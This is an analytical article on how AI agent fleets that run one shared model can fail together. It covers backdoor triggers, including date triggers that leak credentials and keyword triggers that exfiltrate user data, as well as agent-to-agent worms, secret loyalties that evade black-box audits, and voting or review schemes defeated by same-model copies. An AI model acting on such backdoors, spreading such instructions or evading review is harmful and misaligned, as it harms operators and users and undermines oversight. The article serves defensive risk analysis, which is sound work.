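Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, apply the same decomposition to trading agents and estimate the variance that remains however many agents are added. They gave seven language models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and true value. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of models could not bring it below 0.010, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.5. This figure measures how similarly different models trade, so it does not estimate $\rho$ for a backdoor, but it shows that a correlation large enough to matter can arise without identical weights.

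A company could test one of its agents very thoroughly and still know only $p$. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for cases where agents on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. It warns that agents that are safe individually aren't necessarily safe together.

### How nuclear engineers calculate common-cause failure

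A nuclear reactor has several pumps or valves ready to do the same job, but a shared cause can make them fail together. Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline on modelling such failures to the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975.

The simplest calculation uses a beta factor, $\beta$, the share of a component's failures that come from the common cause. As PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for engineering software, explains, the method assumes that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs. If each of $n$ components fails with a small probability $q$, then

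$$P(\text{all } n \text{ fail})\approx \beta q+\bigl[(1-\beta)q\bigr]^n.$$

If $q$ is 0.01 and $\beta$ is 0.1, two pumps fail together with a probability of about 0.00108, almost eleven times the 0.0001 expected if they failed independently. A third pump lowers the probability only to about 0.00100, and further identical pumps barely reduce it.

When failures are rare, $\beta$ is nearly equal to the correlation $\rho$. If a tenth of each agent's chance of compromise came from the shared model and the rest from causes specific to that agent, $\rho$ would be about 0.1. $\beta$ is 1 for the presence of a backdoor in the weights, because copies with identical weights either all contain it or all lack it.

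The alpha-factor model gives a separate fraction for failures that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on, so unlike a beta factor, it can describe an event that disables 30 agents out of 1,000. O'Connor and Mosleh's *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment of Common Cause* lists it among the most widely adopted methods. But estimating the fractions requires failure data. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* draws on 15 years of failure reports from nuclear plants, and operators of agent fleets have no comparable records.

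The NRC, the United States nuclear regulator, finds that a higher potential for common-cause failure often contributes substantially to the risk from a safety lapse. But according to a separate NRC report on its risk models, uncertainties in the modelling can also lead to overestimates. One difficulty is deciding which components belong in the same group. If a backdoor works only in the coding harness, for example, the group would be the company's 600 coding agents, not all 1,000.

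The comparison with reactors also has a limit. Spare pumps protect a plant as long as one of them works, but a single compromised agent in a fleet can do harm, and more of them usually do more. The company therefore needs to know how the damage grows with the number of compromised agents.

### When damage grows faster than the fleet

If each compromised agent does the same amount of damage, the expected total is proportional to $Np$, whether or not the agents share a model. Sharing a model changes the expected total when the damage per agent depends on how many are compromised.

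Assume that the company's staff can repair 50 compromised agents at a cost of 1 unit each, and that every agent beyond the fiftieth costs 10 units. For $k$ compromised agents, the loss is

$$L(k)=\begin{cases}k, & k\leq 50,\\ 50+10(k-50), & k>50.\end{cases}$$

Both fleets have 10 compromised agents on average. In the separate fleet, the chance of more than 50 compromised agents is less than one in a billion billion, so the expected loss is about 10 units. The shared fleet has a 1 per cent chance of losing $50+10\times 950=9{,}550$ units, so its expected loss is 95.5 units.

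In proportional terms, damage grows fastest near the threshold. Doubling a shared fleet from 50 to 100 agents raises the expected loss elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.5 units, while doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000 agents only slightly more than doubles the loss, from 95.5 to 195.5. Damage would keep growing faster than the fleet only if each further agent added more damage than the one before it. If the company increased its repair capacity in proportion to the fleet, the loss per agent would stay constant.

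Separate models also lose much of their advantage if the fleet outgrows the repair staff. With 10,000 agents and the same repair capacity of 50, a separate fleet would have about 100 compromised agents at almost any time and an expected loss of about 550 units. A shared fleet would have an expected loss of 995.5 units, less than twice as much.

In a real company, exhausted responders could create such a threshold. Nagaraj and Lee compare the harm an agent could do with the harm its controls can prevent or reverse in time. In their illustration, an agent can do 1 unit of harm and its controls can handle 1.5 units. In calm conditions, only 30 per cent of the agent's potential for harm is active and the controls work fully, which leaves 1.2 units of spare capacity. Under stress, the potential harm rises to 2.2 units, while overloaded reviewers and weaker detection cut the controls to 40 per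 cent of their capacity, or 0.6 units. The same agent with the same controls then produces 1.6 units of uncontained harm.

Backups can create another threshold in the damage. One deleted repository is easy to restore while a clean copy exists. But if enough compromised agents hold the credentials to delete backups, as in Matsuoka's hypothetical organisation, people may have to rebuild the work from scratch.

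The company may also have no clean agents to fall back on. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by insurers and AI researchers, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) say that most application developers keep a backup model from a different provider ready. This works well for an outage, which everyone notices. It helps against a backdoor only after somebody discovers it, and only if the backup model doesn't have the same one. Without a clean alternative, the company would have to stop the work or do it by hand.

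Some damage grows more slowly than the number of compromised agents. Suppose one compromised email agent is enough to steal a customer database worth 1,000 units, and stealing the same data again causes no further loss. The separate fleet almost certainly contains at least one such agent, so its expected loss is nearly 1,000 units, compared with 10 for the shared fleet.

These opposite results follow from one inequality. If the cost per additional agent never falls as the number rises, and no compromise means no loss, then $L(k)\leq \frac{k}{N}L(N)$ for every $k$. Taking averages gives

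$$E[L(K)]\leq \frac{E[K]}{N}L(N)=p\,L(N).$$

The right-hand side is the expected loss of the shared fleet, so for this kind of damage, one shared model is the worst arrangement at a given $p$. If each additional agent adds no more damage than the one before, the inequality reverses and sharing is the best arrangement. A company that fears both kinds of damage, such as deleted systems and stolen secrets, has to estimate which would harm it more.

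Ross and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of adding copies. In a simulated market, they replaced randomly acting traders with agents that all ran one model, and repeated this for three models. When the agents received mixed commentary, prices followed the true value more closely than with random traders alone. When every agent received the same misleading commentary, which claimed that the stated value was 25 to 30 per cent too high, the average pricing error grew with the agents' share of the market. It reached five to seven times the level with random traders alone. The models had no backdoor, and each setting had only three runs, so the result shows how a shared error can accumulate but not how fast backdoor damage would grow.

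### Does a popular model attract more attacks?

The probability $p$ that a model contains a backdoor might rise with the number of agents that run on it, because attackers have more reason to target a model when one successful attack would reach more agents. A pump, by contrast, is no more likely to fail because other plants have bought the same pump.

Nagaraj and Lee work out when an attacker would prefer the shared model to a single isolated target. Suppose that an attack on the shared model does harm $M$ through each of $N$ agents, costs $c_s$ to carry out and brings an expected penalty $\Pi$ if investigators identify the attacker. The isolated target offers harm $v$ at cost $c_o$. If $\lambda$ is the value the attacker places on each unit of harm, the shared model is the better target when

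$$N>N^*=\frac{c_s+\Pi-c_o+\lambda v}{\lambda M}.$$

For example, if $c_s$ is 400, $\Pi$ is 200, $c_o$ is 100, $v$ is 10 and $M$ is 1, an attacker with $\lambda=1$ would choose the shared model once more than 510 agents use it. Doubling the cost of attacking it to 800 raises the threshold to 910. At the original cost, an attacker who values harm ten times as much has a threshold of 60. Better protection can therefore deter someone who wants easy money but have little effect on a hostile state.

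In one model of an attack, the attacker can raise the chance of success, $p$, by putting in more effort. A larger fleet is a more valuable target, so the attacker tries harder, and $p$ rises in proportion to the number of agents, $N$, until it reaches 1. Until then, expected damage is proportional to $N^2$, even if each compromised agent does the same damage. If $p$ were 1 per cent for 1,000 agents and 2 per cent for 2,000, doubling the fleet would raise the average number of compromised agents from 10 to 40.

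For this purpose, though, $N$ should count every agent that runs the model anywhere. If a million instances already use it, a company adding another 1,000 makes the prize only 0.1 per cent larger. The company's choice between a popular and an obscure model affects $p$ much more than the size of its own fleet does.

A popular model may also be safer, because its developer can afford better security and more people examine its behaviour. In the example with limited repair capacity, a shared model would have to be almost ten times safer, with a 0.105 per cent chance of compromise, to have the same expected loss as 1,000 separate models with a 1 per cent chance each. That doesn't seem impossible when the alternative is a derivative from an unknown uploader, but no one has measured either probability.

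The record of past incidents can't settle the matter. Nagaraj and Lee argue that most known cyberattacks come from people seeking profit from weakly protected targets, so the record contains little information about people who would attack a shared model. This is a reasonable warning against relying on the absence of recorded attacks. It also makes their theory hard to test, because we would expect that absence whether such attackers are rare or don't exist.

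### Counting agents by what they can reach

The formulas so far treat all agents alike, although their permissions differ. Nagaraj and Lee assign each agent a reach, which is the harm it could do if fully activated. The company can estimate this from the agent's permissions before anything goes wrong. Nagaraj and Lee keep separate totals for different kinds of harm, such as lost money and lost privacy, because there is no fixed way to convert one into another.

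If agent $i$ has reach $r_i$, the expected harm is $p\sum_i r_i$ in both fleets. The variance is

$$p(1-p)\sum_i r_i^2 \quad\text{for separate models,}\qquad p(1-p)\Bigl(\sum_i r_i\Bigr)^2 \quad\text{for one shared model.}$$

Suppose that 20 of the company's 600 coding agents have broad permissions and can do 100 units of harm each. The other 580 can do 1 unit each, the 300 email agents can do 2 units each, and the 100 reviewers can do none. The total reach is 3,180 units, and the 20 agents with broad permissions account for 63 per cent of it. One more coding agent with broad permissions would add 100 units, while 500 more read-only reviewers would add none, even though they would make the fleet 50 per cent larger.

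Unequal reach also makes the separate fleet less safe than its size suggests. When all agents were equal, sharing a model multiplied the standard deviation by about 32. With these permissions, the factor is only about 7, because even the separate fleet depends heavily on 20 agents. It spreads risk only as well as about 50 equal agents would.

### Why insurers worry about accumulated losses

Insurers call this problem accumulation risk, the danger that one event will lead to claims on many policies. If an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of losing 10 million dollars through a compromised model, it will pay an average of 100 million dollars a year. If the companies use unrelated models, the standard deviation is about 31 million dollars, and a moderate reserve covers the claims in almost any year. If they all use one model, the insurer has a 1 per cent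 chance each year of owing 10 billion dollars, a hundred times its average annual payout.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who told the *Financial Times* that insurers may be able to absorb one customer's large loss but can't easily price correlated losses from the failure of an AI provider. Trout and colleagues, including Kalinich, attribute more than 80 per cent of deployments to three providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

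That figure doesn't mean that one backdoor would reach 80 per cent of deployments. Trout and colleagues point out that each provider maintains several families of models, which can fail in different ways. They also argue that replacing models frequently limits how long a hidden fault can build up. This would help against a dormant backdoor if the new model didn't inherit it. Even a backdoor that reached every insurer or customer wouldn't necessarily cost each of them the same. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) makes this point about insurers that use a common model themselves, because each insurer's own data, fine-tuning and calculations can turn the same error into different losses.

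Trout and colleagues report that, for now, insurers limit their exposure by excluding some losses, such as large outages at a model provider, and by capping policies at tens of millions of dollars. These measures protect the insurer, but an excluded loss stays with the company that suffered it, and many companies could suffer one at the same time. In Trout and colleagues' worst case, a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. They present this as a possibility, not a forecast, and say the shared vulnerabilities demonstrated so far have not caused a major loss.

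To price the risk, insurers would need to know which customers depend on which models, just as they know which insured houses are on a particular coast. Trout and colleagues say that nobody tracks this systematically. Products from different vendors can run on the same base model, and even counting the models' developers can overstate how independent the models are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

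## What decides whether the copies act together?

The loss calculations so far counted every agent on a backdoored model as compromised, which gives an upper limit. A copy does harm only after it encounters the trigger, the model responds, and the harness carries out the resulting action. The company has one very large emergency if this happens to hundreds of copies in the same hour, but a series of small incidents if it happens to one copy a month, and in that case it may find the backdoor after the first.

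For agent $i$, let $e_i$ be the probability that it meets the trigger in a given period, $r_i$ the probability that the model then produces the payload, and $g_i$ the probability that the harness executes it. The expected number of agents that act is

$$E[K_{\text{act}}]=\sum_i e_i\,r_i\,g_i.$$

Suppose the trigger reaches 60 per cent of the invented company's 1,000 agents, and 94 per cent of those respond. If every harness executes the payload, $1{,}000\times 0.6\times 0.94=564$ agents act. If 30 per cent of the harnesses block it, about 395 do.

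Suppose 1,000 agents run on one compromised model, an average of 60 per cent of them meet the trigger, and each agent that meets it has a 94 per cent chance of acting on it. On average, 564 agents act, but the spread around that average depends on how the trigger reaches them. If an email containing the trigger goes to exactly 600 agents and each responds independently, the standard deviation is about 6 agents. If each of the 1,000 agents independently has a 60 per cent chance of meeting the trigger, it is about 16. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the trigger reaches every agent and a 40 per cent chance that it reaches none, either about 940 agents act or none do, and the standard deviation is about 460.

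A rare local trigger produces a different pattern. If each agent independently has a 0.001 chance of meeting it on a given day, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 63\%.$$

On average, one agent a day meets this trigger, and the chance that six or more do so on the same day is about 0.06 per cent. With 10,000 agents, at least one would almost certainly meet it every day, but on average only 0.1 per cent of them would. Adding copies therefore makes the first activation happen sooner but does not make the other copies activate with it. A single activation is enough for an attacker who needs only one agent to steal a database, but not for one who wants to delete every repository at once.

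### Where the trigger appears

Yang and colleagues distinguished triggers in the user's request from triggers in what the agent observes while working. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), a study of data theft by backdoored agents, cites BadAgent as an attack whose trigger can be in the agent's environment. For a fleet, the main question is how many instances read the place that contains the trigger.

| Where the trigger appears | Instances that meet it in the invented company | When they meet it |
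|---|---|---|
| One user's request or one private email | Usually one | At unrelated times |
| A message to a company-wide mailing list | Up to 300 email agents, and any others that read the message | Within minutes or hours |
| The date in the system prompt | Every instance whose harness supplies the date | At the first session after the date changes |
| A file in a shared code repository | Up to 600 coding agents, and reviewers that open the file | As their tasks lead them to the file |
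| Another agent's output | The agents that read that output | One after another |

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) tested triggers made of ordinary words in users' requests. The backdoor, Back-Reveal, responds to combinations of one to five terms from a particular field, such as "memory" and "care" for people who look after dementia patients. The agent then retrieves stored information about the user and sends it to the attacker in what looks like a search request.

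The researchers planted the backdoor in three models from different families, with between 7 and 20 billion parameters, and tested each in livestreaming, dementia care and education. In each configuration, between 94.3 and 98.8 per cent of 1,000 triggered requests produced the two malicious tool calls in the right order. The lowest rate was for a one-word trigger and the highest for a five-word one. The user data was synthetic and the tools ran in a closed-off environment, so the experiment measured how the models responded, not whether a theft from a real company would succeed.

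A trigger of this kind can reach only a few agents in one fleet and almost all of them in another. In the invented company, few users would mention dementia care. In a company whose 1,000 agents all advise carers, most agents could encounter the trigger on their first day.

Zhang and Pei also sent the models 5,000 general requests per configuration. One-word triggers caused false activations in 0.8 to 1.2 per cent of them, and longer triggers in 0.3 per cent or less. Even a rate of 0.1 per cent, which is low for one assistant, would cause 100 accidental activations a day in a fleet of 1,000 agents that each handle 100 general requests daily. A test with no false activations in 5,000 requests would still be consistent with a true rate of 0.06 per cent, or 60 activations a day in the same fleet. An attacker who wants a backdoor to stay hidden in a large fleet therefore needs a much more selective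 trigger than these experiments could verify.

A date trigger needs no message from the attacker. In *Sleeper Cell* (March 2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters to use a command line. When its system prompt gave a date between 2015 and 2025, the model issued the command the user had asked for. When the date was in 2026, it usually added a second command that sent the attacker the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords. On average across the test settings, the backdoor activated in 99.6 per cent of cases with the trigger and 0.7 per cent of cases without it.

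The model has no clock, so it depends on the harness for the date. If all 1,000 harnesses supplied the date and a command line, about 996 agents would activate on their first suitable request of the new year. An agent in the middle of a long task might keep the old date in its context for hours, and one whose harness never states the date might not activate. The figure of 996 is an extrapolation, because Pallakonda and colleagues tested only one tool, one payload and one kind of trigger, on synthetic requests.

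A time trigger can also work without a stated date. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists a project that trained models with backdoors that activate on news headlines from after the models' training data ended. Agents would encounter this trigger whenever they happened to read recent news.

Triggers in a shared repository also reach agents at different times, but over a shorter period. Suppose each of the 600 coding agents does 20 tasks a day, and each task has a 5 per cent chance of requiring a particular file. If that file contains the trigger, about 385 agents will have encountered it by the end of the first day and about 523 by the end of the second. A response team that notices the first activations within an hour could remove the file before most agents reach it, an opportunity it would not have with a date trigger.

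Agents may also pass the trigger to one another. In Back-Reveal, the attacker's server returned text that contained the trigger words. The model could repeat them in its reply, and their presence in the conversation could reactivate the backdoor on later turns, even if the user never mentioned them. The same might happen when one agent reads another's reply, although Zhang and Pei did not test this. If three other agents read an activated agent's output, the output contains the trigger half the time, and the trigger activates 94 per cent of the agents that read it, each activation leads to an average of $3\times0.5\times0.94=1.41$ more, so a trigger that reached one agent could spread to much of the fleet.

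### Why identical models respond differently

Differences in the harness reduce the number of copies that act together. The system prompt can lack the date that a trigger requires, or it can surround the trigger with text that weakens the response. An agent also can't carry out the payload without the necessary tools. Back-Reveal, for example, needs access to both stored user information and an outside connection. If an agent has the right tool but lacks permission to use it, the model requests the action and the harness blocks it.

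The format of the tool calls also affects how many copies respond. If the company divided its 600 coding instances equally between the two coding agents in which the Lazarus edit succeeded 74.8 and 26.2 per cent of the time, and all of them met the trigger, about 303 would respond, 224 in the first group and 79 in the second.

Random sampling is a weaker source of variety than one might expect. A model gives each possible next token a score $z_j$, and the harness or server chooses a temperature $\tau$ that controls how random the choice is:

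$$P(j)=\frac{e^{z_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/\tau}}.$$

Sampling makes copies differ when the backdoor is weak, but has little effect when it is strong. In a simplified case, the model has only two options, one of which starts the payload. If that option's score is 5 points higher, the model chooses it 99.3 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 92.4 per cent of the time at 2. If its score is only half a point higher, the figures are 62 and 56 per cent.

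Pallakonda and colleagues tested a backdoor at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. It activated in every triggered test at temperatures up to 0.7, and its activation rate never fell below 97.8 per cent at higher ones. A company therefore couldn't rely on randomness to stop its agents from acting at the same time.

With a weaker backdoor, the copies would act over a longer period. One possible reading of Hu and colleagues' result is that the trigger has an 8 per cent chance of activating the backdoor on each attempt. If 600 agents met such a trigger repeatedly, about 48 would act on the first encounter and nearly 560 would have acted by the 32nd encounter. That total is close to the 564 in the first example, but the company would have more time to intervene.

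At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Copies with exactly the same context then normally give the same answer, so if 600 agents read the same email in identical contexts, the backdoor could activate in all of them or in none. An intermediate number is more likely if the agents have different instructions and task histories. The 94 per cent in the opening calculation is a rate across many differently worded requests, so it can't be used to predict how many agents will activate when they all read the same email in identical contexts.

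### Three routes to a fleet

Matsuoka distinguishes three ways a hidden rule can reach enough agents to cause large-scale harm. In the first, the rule is already in a model or add-on when the organisation installs it, and a later broadcast supplies the trigger. A backdoor in shared weights normally arrives this way, so it doesn't need to spread between agents.

In the second case, the agents have no backdoor when the company installs them. Someone later plants the rule in shared memory, a configuration file or a document store. The first message stores the rule, and another, perhaps weeks later, activates it. Neither message has to contain the whole attack, so each may look less suspicious than a direct order to delete files.

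In the third, one compromised agent passes the rule to others, the way a computer worm spreads. Some agent must carry the rule first, but this can happen even if the model's developer did nothing wrong.

Matsuoka also points out that the person who plants a backdoor, the person who triggers it and the person who benefits can be different people. An attacker might plant a backdoor for quiet spying and keep the trigger secret for years. Someone else who discovered the trigger could broadcast it and activate the whole fleet at a time the attacker never intended.

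### When spread between agents sustains itself

A company might test two groups of agents separately, find that an infection dies out in each, and conclude that the fleet is safe. Matsuoka shows why this can be wrong with an example of two classes. The networked agents, $N$, can write messages and shared files. The more isolated tool agents, $S$, read some of what the networked agents produce. Each entry in the following matrix is the average number of new agents that one carrier compromises before somebody removes it:

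$$B=\begin{pmatrix}0.75 & 0.40\\ 0.55 & 0.45\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the first row, a carrier in $N$ compromises an average of 0.75 other agents in $N$ and 0.40 in $S$. In the second row, a carrier in $S$ compromises an average of 0.55 agents in $N$ and 0.45 in $S$. An infection confined to either class would die out, because each carrier would compromise fewer than one other agent on average.

Traffic between the classes changes the result. If there are 100 carriers in $N$ at the start, the next generation has 75 in $N$ and 40 in $S$, a total of 115. The generation after that has about 78 in $N$ and 48 in $S$, a total of about 126. The total soon grows by about 9 per cent per generation.

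The spectral radius gives this long-run growth factor. For any matrix, it is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, the factors by which the matrix stretches or shrinks certain special mixtures of the two classes. Here it is

$$\rho(B)=\frac{1.20+\sqrt{0.97}}{2}\approx 1.092.$$

(This $\rho$ is unrelated to the correlation between agents.) Above 1, the expected number of new compromises grows at first. Below 1, it shrinks.

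The threshold can also be worked out by following the infection from $N$ to $S$ and back. One carrier in $N$ directly compromises 0.75 others there. It also compromises 0.40 agents in $S$, and their successors within $S$ raise that to $0.40/(1-0.45)\approx0.73$ in total. These send back $0.73\times0.55\approx0.40$ new carriers to $N$. Each carrier in $N$ therefore leads to about 1.15 others in its own class once the detour through $S$ counts, which is enough to keep the infection going. If $a$ and $d$ are the rates within the two classes, both below 1, and $b$ and $c$ are the rates between them, the infection sustains itself when

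$$bc>(1-a)(1-d).$$

In this example, 0.22 is greater than 0.1375. Matsuoka also gives a case with stronger isolation and faster removal. The spectral radius in that case is only 0.381, but agents still occasionally compromise one another.

All these numbers are invented, as Matsuoka acknowledges. The calculation covers only early spread, before uninfected agents become scarce. Even an infection with a growth factor above 1 can die out by chance. With a growth factor of 1.092 per generation, the expected number of new compromises takes about eight generations to double, whereas a date trigger or a broadcast can activate hundreds of copies in a single step. Matsuoka therefore treats a common release or broadcast as an outside event and leaves it out of the matrix.

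### What a worm adds

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, measured the third route without any backdoor in the weights. They used OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents, with more than 40,000 active instances. Each instance loads a configuration file at startup. In the experiment, an infected agent tried to persuade another to add malicious instructions to that file, either directly in a message or through a web page or add-on. After a restart, the new victim was supposed to carry out the instructions and pass them on.

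The researchers ran 2,250 trials with five models, three delivery methods and three payloads. They counted a trial as a success only if the instructions stayed in the file, ran after a restart and reached the next conversation. Overall, 63 per cent of trials succeeded, and the rate ranged from 40 to 84 per cent depending on the model. Malicious add-ons succeeded most often, at 82 per cent across all five models.

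Peer spread lets an attacker reach agents on models that contain no backdoor. If 600 of the company's agents ran a backdoored model and the other 400 ran a clean one, a broadcast trigger could activate at most 600. A worm sent by one of those 600 might infect some of the other 400. *AgentWorm* did not test this combination.

Unlike a shared backdoor, the worm must also persuade each new victim, and its instructions can change as they spread. In tests of up to five successive infections, chains that used add-ons averaged 4.8 steps, while those that used direct messages averaged 3.0, because each agent reworded the instructions and made them vaguer.

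Repeated attempts helped the worm, but less than they would have if each attempt were independent. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the success rate rose from 54 per cent on the first attempt to 78 per cent after up to three. Three independent attempts at 54 per cent each would have given 90 per cent. Some combinations of model, delivery method and payload probably failed every time, which is another way copies of one model behave alike.

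An agent could also spread the worm without carrying out its payload. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the commands the payloads needed, none of the payloads ran, but the worm's instructions stayed in the agent's configuration file in 75 per cent of trials and reached the next conversation in 70 per cent. The researchers call such agents "asymptomatic carriers". Running the tools in a sandbox stopped the worm completely, because changes to the configuration file disappeared when the session ended. Restarting a sandbox would not remove a backdoor in the model's weights, although the sandbox could still limit what the payload reached.

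Zhang and colleagues also projected an infection across 40,000 agents, assuming that each agent had five contacts per cycle. With a 5 per cent chance of cleaning up each infected agent, about 95 to 97 per cent would eventually be infected at any one time. They ran the real tests on one machine, without the heavy message traffic or human observers of a public channel, and they expect slower spread in practice. The tests are good evidence that agents can infect one another, but the projection is much weaker evidence about how far an infection would go.

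### When the model chooses the moment

All these attacks depend on a rule that fixes in advance what activates the model and what it then does. A secret loyalty could be more flexible. It is a hidden tendency to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation, known as the principal. A model with the broadest form of this loyalty would judge when it had an opportunity to help the principal and which action to take.

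A broad loyalty to a principal could let copies act together without a broadcast. If 1,000 agents with the same loyalty all learnt that their principal faced an election or a lawsuit, many might separately reach the same conclusion. Their actions could still differ. For example, a coding agent might weaken a program while an email agent withheld a message. Defenders would have no single phrase to block or payload to look for. But each copy's judgement would also depend on its task and what it knew, so the loyalty might produce scattered actions instead of a simultaneous attack.

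Researchers disagree about how hard it would be to create a backdoor that makes a model serve a particular principal, such as a government or company. A capable model already contains information about the major governments and companies and roughly what they want, so training might only need to link a cue to that information. But training the model to pursue a principal's goals reliably in unfamiliar situations could take many more examples than training a fixed response to a phrase.

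In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger built a limited version, described in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to favour one politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the model was supposed to encourage the user to take harmful action. Otherwise, it was supposed to behave as a normal assistant.

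The loyalty activated in about 70 per cent of suitable test conversations at all three model sizes. It appeared in no more than 2.5 per cent of conversations where the condition was absent, and no more than 1 per cent where the views favoured a different politician. The researchers questioned the models in five ways without examining their weights. These methods revealed the loyalty only when the auditors knew which politician to ask about, and even then the highest detection rate for these three models was 17 per cent.

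For comparison, Lamerton and Roger also trained the 7-billion-parameter model to praise the politician after a fixed sentence. This backdoor reached 100 per cent activation after fewer than 1,000 training examples, while the loyalty's training set contained about 60,000 conversations. The difference supports the view that a loyalty is harder to instil than a fixed trigger. It doesn't show how many examples a broad loyalty would need, because many of the 60,000 conversations were designed to keep the loyalty narrow.

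The researchers defined both the condition and the kind of response during training, so the models did not independently decide when to act. The behaviour was less reliable in new settings. When an automated auditor knew both the politician and the condition, the three models showed the loyalty in only 40 to 50 per cent of its conversations. Even those figures are hard to interpret, because the smallest model gave similar-looking answers in 70 per cent of such conversations before any loyalty training.

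Lamerton and Roger tested individual models in conversation, without tools or contact with other copies. Because the condition concerned one user's views, copies with this loyalty would probably encounter it in separate conversations at different times, much as they would a rare local trigger.

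## Can agents catch one another's backdoor, and do different models help?

A company can guard against its agents' mistakes by having several agents vote on a risky command or having one review what another has written. But if the agents that check the work run the same backdoored model as the agent that did it, the check may fail when the backdoor is triggered.

Suppose five agents vote on whether to run a command, and each votes wrongly 10 per cent of the time for reasons unrelated to the others. At least three of them are wrong with probability

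$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{5-k}\approx 0.0086,$$

or about 0.86 per cent, so the vote goes wrong almost twelve times less often than a single agent. Now suppose all five run a model whose backdoor activates in 94 per cent of triggered cases, and the document they are voting on contains the trigger. With 0.94 in place of 0.1 and 0.06 in place of 0.9, the same formula gives 99.8 per cent. The company would have been slightly safer with one agent.

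That figure assumes the five copies activate independently. If they all acted alike, as copies with identical contexts can, the vote would give the wrong result about 94 per cent of the time.

Voting helps against a weak backdoor. If each copy had an independent 8 per cent chance of activating, a malicious majority would form in only 0.45 per cent of cases. Voting stops helping when the activation rate reaches 50 per cent, and several backdoors built by researchers activate far more often than that.

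Where the trigger appears matters as much as the activation rate. If only one voter has read the email that contains it, the backdoor stays dormant in the other four copies, and they judge the proposed command as a clean model would. The company can therefore benefit from showing voters different material, unless the decision depends on the document that contains the trigger.

A stricter voting rule alone gives limited protection. If all five copies had to approve, a malicious command would still pass in 73 per cent of triggered cases ($0.94^5$). The rule would also block 41 per cent of harmless commands, assuming that each agent wrongly rejects one in ten. Replacing one copy with an agent on a clean, unrelated model helps much more under this rule. If that agent wrongly approves 10 per cent of malicious commands, only 7.8 per cent pass. Under majority voting, the same replacement makes almost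 no difference, because the four remaining copies still supply the three votes needed about 98 per cent of the time.

### When every member is faulty

Computer scientists have long studied a harder version of the problem, in which faulty components may send false messages, and different ones to different recipients. They call these Byzantine faults. A classical result holds that $n$ components can reach reliable agreement despite $f$ faulty ones only if

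$$n\geq 3f+1,$$

unless the messages carry signatures that nobody can forge.

An honest component collecting replies can wait for only $n-f$ of them, because the $f$ faulty components may never answer. Up to $f$ of the replies it receives may be false, which could leave only $n-2f$ honest ones. The honest replies are certain to outnumber the false ones only if $n-2f>f$, so $n$ must be greater than $3f$.

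The invented company's 1,000 agents can tolerate at most 333 faulty ones. If a trigger activates all 1,000, then $f=n$ and the condition becomes $n\geq 3n+1$, which no fleet can meet. Adding copies doesn't help, because each one raises $f$ as well as $n$. Signatures don't help either, because they prove only which agent sent a message, and a compromised agent signs with its own genuine key. The theorem guarantees agreement among honest components, but the fleet has none when every agent is compromised.

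A trigger that reaches only 300 agents would stay within the limit. But the company would have to know in advance that no trigger could reach more than 333, and it can't know this without knowing the trigger.

### A reviewer with the author's weights

Suppose the company's 100 reviewing agents run the same model as its 600 coding agents. When a repository file contains the trigger, a coding agent inserts a malicious change 94 per cent of the time. If a clean reviewer caught 90 per cent of these changes, $0.94\times0.10=0.094$, or 9.4 per cent, of triggered tasks would end with a malicious change in the product.

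If the reviewer reads the same file, and the backdoor makes it approve the change 94 per cent of the time, the share becomes

$$0.94\times(0.94+0.06\times0.10)\approx 88.9\%.$$

This requires a backdoor with a payload for reviewers as well as for coders. If the backdoor only adds a download command, a read-only reviewer can't run it, and the strange output might even alert someone. The trigger must also appear in what the reviewer reads. If the reviewer sees only the proposed change and the trigger isn't in it, the reviewer's backdoor stays dormant and the figure is again 9.4 per cent.

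McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026) came close to testing a dormant reviewer in *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They built a chain of agents that all ran on the same model. Three agents planned a program, an "engineer" wrote it, and a quality-assurance agent reviewed it. In the malicious condition, they changed only the engineer's instructions, telling it to insert subtle bugs that looked like honest mistakes and to add misleading comments.

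In one version of the chain, the engineer's code was final regardless of the reviewer's report. In the other, a "fixer" agent could rewrite the code if the reviewer reported a problem. The researchers ran both versions on 164 short Python problems with ten models, from 0.27 to 27 billion parameters. The table shows the share of problems solved with five of these models.

| Model | Honest engineer, no fixer | Malicious engineer, no fixer | Malicious engineer, with fixer |
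|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 0.8 billion | 23.2% | 23.2% | 23.2% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 91.5% | 70.7% | 92.1% |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion | 97.6% | 43.9% | 97.0% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 84.1% | 56.7% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 84.1% | 60.4% | 81.1% |

Sabotage lowered the largest Qwen model's score by 53.7 percentage points without a fixer and by 0.6 points with one. The smallest models' scores did not fall, because these models already failed most problems and were too weak to carry out the malicious instruction. Larger models were generally better at both inserting and repairing bugs.

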